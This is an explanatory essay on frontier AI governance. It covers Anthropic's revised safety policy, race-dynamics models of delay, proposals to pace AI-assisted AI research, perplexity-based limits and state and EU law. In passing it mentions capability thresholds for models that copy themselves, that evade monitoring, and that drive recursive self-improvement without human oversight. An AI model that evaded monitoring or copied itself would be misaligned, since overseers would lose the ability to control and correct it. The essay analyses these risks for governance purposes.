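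A public threshold also helps a company get safety work done. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, thinks the company's defences against jailbreaks on biological weapons would be weaker without one. Building those defences required help from many departments with other priorities, and a published goal gave those departments a reason to cooperate.

The main reason to leave room for judgement is that the first thresholds were guesses, and some were set at the wrong level. In 2023, Anthropic planned to require stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. A year later, it decided that this ability, at the level it had first set, didn't call for those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more tests. If the company had kept its original rule, it would have spent limited security resources on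 safeguards it no longer thought necessary.

It is hard to tell a correction from an excuse when a company changes a standard close to a deadline. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its next security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the narrower standard. It argued that the few employees capable of such a theft hardly affected the risk, since people seeking help with weapons were more likely to get it through a jailbreak. That may well be right, but outsiders could not know whether the company would have reached the same conclusion if the release had been a year away.

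A developer could keep most of the benefit of both approaches by applying stricter thresholds at once and looser ones only to models it hasn't started testing. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have corrected its threshold for self-copying models, but Opus 4 would have had to meet the older security standard.

### What version 3 changed

The largest revision was version 3, in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had publicly promised not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. The promise always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, an AI governance research group, traces the exception's history. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version made the exception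 much broader and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

Version 3 dropped the general promise and separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic promises, for instance, to keep its existing protections against biological weapons or adopt better ones. Security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves now appears only among the recommendations. Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the leading models.

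What remains of the promise to delay depends on competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model | Delay development and release until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as the lead is significant |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
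| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row probably describes the most common situation in a close race. The two promises of delay apply only to models past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, so a model that had crossed only the biology threshold wouldn't trigger either. As of August 2026, Anthropic hadn't found that any model had crossed the research threshold. Its training pause after the July incidents was therefore voluntary, an option the policy leaves open in cases the table doesn't cover.

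The new policy does make it harder for Anthropic to quietly use competitors as an excuse. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

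### The argument over the change

Karnofsky's main defence is that the old promise distorted the company's judgement of its own models. If Anthropic had declared a model past the next thresholds for biology or AI research, the policy would have required security against the most capable states. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that in about two years without pausing development or slowing it drastically. The people assessing the models knew that their conclusion could force such a pause or slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't think they reached unreasonable conclusions, but describes strong pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities.

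Karnofsky also doubts that a lone pause would persuade anyone. There may be a long period when a developer can't rule out danger but can't yet demonstrate it to others. A company that stopped during that period would probably look alarmist while its rivals raised money and caught up.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think a company that can't get its safeguards ready in time can pause and fall behind, invoke the exception and argue that its own model adds little risk, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave a promise in place that nobody will follow. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover models used only inside the company and give its reasons for going ahead.

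They still expect the change to make dangerous releases more likely, because a company that breaks a promise to pause attracts far more attention than one that publishes a report admitting high risk and carries on. They also worry that other developers may copy the weaker commitments without the reports, and that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress. If the real problem is collective action, they argue, the company should push harder for regulation than it had so far.

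Some critics lost trust in Anthropic because it had let people believe the promise to pause was binding. One commenter had expected the company to weaken its commitments eventually, and objected more to Karnofsky treating the lack of regulation as a given.

Karnofsky's point about distorted judgement is the strongest argument for the change, partly because it is an admission from inside the company. But if a costly consequence puts pressure on the people doing the measuring, a company could instead keep the consequence and have someone else measure. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are a step in that direction, although they don't decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

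Karnofsky also didn't expect such a policy to slow any leading company significantly. Six months later, OpenAI held Astra back for four weeks, partly because of a threshold in its framework. This is evidence that thresholds can affect a company in the middle of a race, but it is weak evidence about whether they could make one pause for years, which Karnofsky feared the old promise would require.

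### How a rival changes the cost of waiting

Competition can raise a company's threshold even if nobody edits the policy. Under the cost rule, F / (F + M), the threshold is just under a 5% chance of danger if a miss (M) is twenty times as bad as a needless delay (F). Suppose a rival will soon release an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, so 80% of the harm would happen anyway. Holding back then prevents only a fifth of M, and the threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. If losing customers to the rival also doubles F, the threshold rises to 33%.

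Each step is reasonable for a company that can't influence its rivals. But if three companies reason this way about one another, all three may release models with a 25% chance of being dangerous, even though each would have held back at 5% if it had expected the others to do the same. OpenAI's 2025 framework contains a milder form of this reasoning. It allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as the company says so publicly and the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

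*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competition in AI development as a race between three companies, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. The company that finishes first has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but faster research leaves less time to learn how to make the models safe, and a catastrophe caused by any company destroys the value of all three.

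Gan then asks how much a month of delay must reduce the risk before a company will accept it. The measure of risk is cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe along the way. If one rule binds every company, the prize goes to one of them at any speed, so the only cost of delay is receiving the money later. The required reduction is then the monthly discount rate r, which Gan sets at 0.25%. A company in a race requires

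N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of companies, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. The first term is larger than r because each company counts only its own third of the harm it adds. The second is the value of taking the prize from others. With three companies, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the total is about 8.3%, or 33 times the figure under a common rule.

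| Case | Computing spent on capability research | Months to the end of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One slows to the common-rule pace, two respond freely | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 69 for one, about 20 for the others | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
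| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |

A company that holds back alone achieves only 27% of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound everyone. Its rivals arrive only about two months later than they otherwise would.

These numbers are illustrative. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing companies would spend half their computing on research. The large gap between racing and the common rule is therefore partly built into the model. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%, and a racing company requires a reduction of 1.7%, instead of 8.3%, to accept a month's delay. The direction of the result stays the same, but the case for a very long slowdown is weaker.

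The companies in the model also choose one speed for the whole race, so they can't react when a rival catches up. But Gan's formula for the odds of winning can show how the incentive changes with a lead. If w is a company's chance of winning, another month of delay costs it

r + κ × 3w × (1 − w) / (3w + 1)

as a share of its expected value. That is 2.75% for a company level with two rivals, 2.35% for one that is a year ahead, 1.5% at two years and 0.9% at three. A company that has fallen a year behind both rivals also loses about 2.35%. The pressure to hurry is therefore greatest when the companies are level, and it rises as a rival catches up with the leader.

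Under these assumptions, a company with a one-year lead still has about 85% of the incentive to hurry that it would have in a tie. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead is useful because its lead alone wouldn't make it slow down. A one-month hold only reduces a company's chance of winning from 33.3% to 31.7% if it is level with two rivals. This fits what happened in 2026, when competing companies accepted holds of several weeks but nobody proposed to stop alone for years.

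The model leaves out revenue from customers, so it understates the cost of delaying a finished product. It also treats safety research as a fixed share of computing. When Gan raises that share from 5% to 25% for every company, the companies race faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an oversight committee on the board. It is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In the model, the accord can make each company somewhat safer but does not reduce the incentive to race.

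Gan's common rule would have to bind every company, since each would gain by secretly speeding up. An agreement between competitors to slow down may also raise antitrust concerns. Partly for these reasons, recent proposals for shared limits rely on legislation or on measures outsiders can check.

### A compulsory wait before building the next model

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI without human oversight), and pacing of the frontier. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The most concrete speed limit is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build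 the next one.

Such a wait costs less than its length suggests, because staff can continue with older models. Suppose the next model takes eight months with the old model's help and six with the new one's. With a three-month wait, the company does three eighths of the work at the old speed and the rest at the new speed, which takes 3 + 5/8 × 6 = 6.75 months in total. The wait has added about three weeks. In general, the added time is

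W × (1 − A/B),

where W is the wait, A the time the work takes with the new model and B the time it takes without it.

If the new model made research ten times as fast, the next model would take 0.8 months without the wait and 3.5 months with it. The rule therefore adds little delay while AI contributes modestly, and has its full effect during the runaway progress it is meant to prevent. However much AI speeds up research, evaluators get at least three months before a new model can help build its successor, a minimum that no statistical alarm can guarantee. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm its doubts about Astra, which would fit easily into 60 days, but a large laboratory trial in biology probably wouldn't.

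"Much stronger" is itself a threshold, and it is difficult to define. Suppose it means one doubling of the time horizon beyond the previous model. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a company that releases a model every 2.3 months gains 0.64 doublings each time and would never have to wait. The rule should instead compare each new model with the last one that completed a wait. At the same pace, every second model would then have to wait.

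Regulators would also need to know which models a company uses for its own research, something customers and competitors can't see. Embedded evaluators could check this if they had access to the company's records.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for the plan outside Anthropic. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was using regulation to protect its own position. That objection is somewhat convincing for audits and embedded evaluators, which cost a small company proportionally more. It is less convincing for the waiting period, since the company with the strongest new model would lose the most.

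### A limit on perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested a measure a week earlier, when he proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on perplexity.

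Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next one. If the tokens that actually follow had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n, and perplexity = e^loss.

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two tokens, its perplexity is 4, which means its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Companies calculate it after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

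*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) summarises the plan as a promise by each company not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. A perplexity limit has some advantages over the thresholds in current frameworks, because perplexity doesn't reach a maximum score as a benchmark does, and a company can calculate it before the later stages of training make the model more capable. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

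Kaplan nevertheless gives three reasons it would be a poor limit by itself. The most important is that it does not account for reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of Kaplan's article, also lists the figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
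|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through the far more capable o3. Training compute was a poor basis for scheduling tests for the same reason. Such a limit could now be too strict instead of too loose, given the recent trend break in OpenAI's perplexity data.

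Kaplan's second objection is that a company can change the figure by adjusting how it trains the model or formats the evaluation. Each company also measures loss on its own code. Outsiders can compare how quickly two companies' figures fall, but not the figures themselves, so the same number wouldn't set the same limit for both. An independent body could fix part of this by measuring loss on a secret set of texts, but it would need access to each company's pretrained model.

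The third objection is that companies under the limit would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't cover. Kaplan thinks that could be the more dangerous way to make models stronger, so a rule that slowed pretraining might increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

Pachocki had suggested using other measurements alongside loss, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. oaoage reports that Anthropic wants to combine measures of general capability, of a model's ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and that it plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The division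 of computing power is close to the quantity Gan's common rule would control, and embedded evaluators could verify it from a company's records.

Even a good measure doesn't settle who may move the limit. OpenAI wants the limits to evolve, which Downes (2026) calls a fancy way of saying "there are no limits" in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the proposal. That is too harsh if companies must demonstrate better safeguards before each step. But if each company judges its own demonstration, the proposal has the same weakness as the frameworks it would supplement.

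### What the law requires

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have laws on the most capable models. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They let developers choose their own danger thresholds, and none requires a regulator's approval before a release.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains which thresholds they use and how they assess whether a model has reached them. They must follow that framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and send the state a summary of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A developer may still change its thresholds, but it must publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

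The law therefore makes a company's own threshold binding until the company replaces it. This discourages careless violations, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less in the legal document than in its voluntary policy. Anthropic and OpenAI both have separate documents for their legal obligations. It isn't clear how much of their more ambitious voluntary policies a court could enforce.

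New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. A company could easily lose more than the fine by delaying a leading model for a day.

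The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could find that a company had ignored its own threshold. But a new leading model comes out every few months, so several could be released before the annual audit examined them.

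The European Union goes further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their models haven't reached, and estimate when they expect to reach it. They must leave a safety margin and go ahead with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. The code also calls for lighter evaluations at set trigger points during a model's life, which developers can define by time, training compute, stage of development or other measures. The code covers most parts of a threshold rule, but developers still choose the numbers.

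The AI Act has also given the European Commission the power, since August 2026, to require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before a release, so it would usually act on a model that was already available. It also can't stop a company from using a model for its own research in California.

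The United States has no comparable federal power, but senators were discussing one in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, so if Congress dropped the blocking power and kept the rest, developers could end up with fewer obligations than they have now.

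A Californian bill introduced on 8 December 2026 would regulate speed directly. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), it would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers may spend on frontier AI research and development. It would also make them wait for a set period after the last change to a model's weights before using the model to automate frontier AI research. Meanwhile, they could still test the model, train it further, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. Both rules would apply from April 2027 to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous year and had trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations.

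Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors. The bill's waiting period has an advantage over Amodei's because it starts with any change to the weights, so nobody has to decide whether a model is "much stronger". But a developer that fine-tunes its research model every week would restart the waiting period each time, even if the changes were trivial, and the rule could therefore delay harmless updates.
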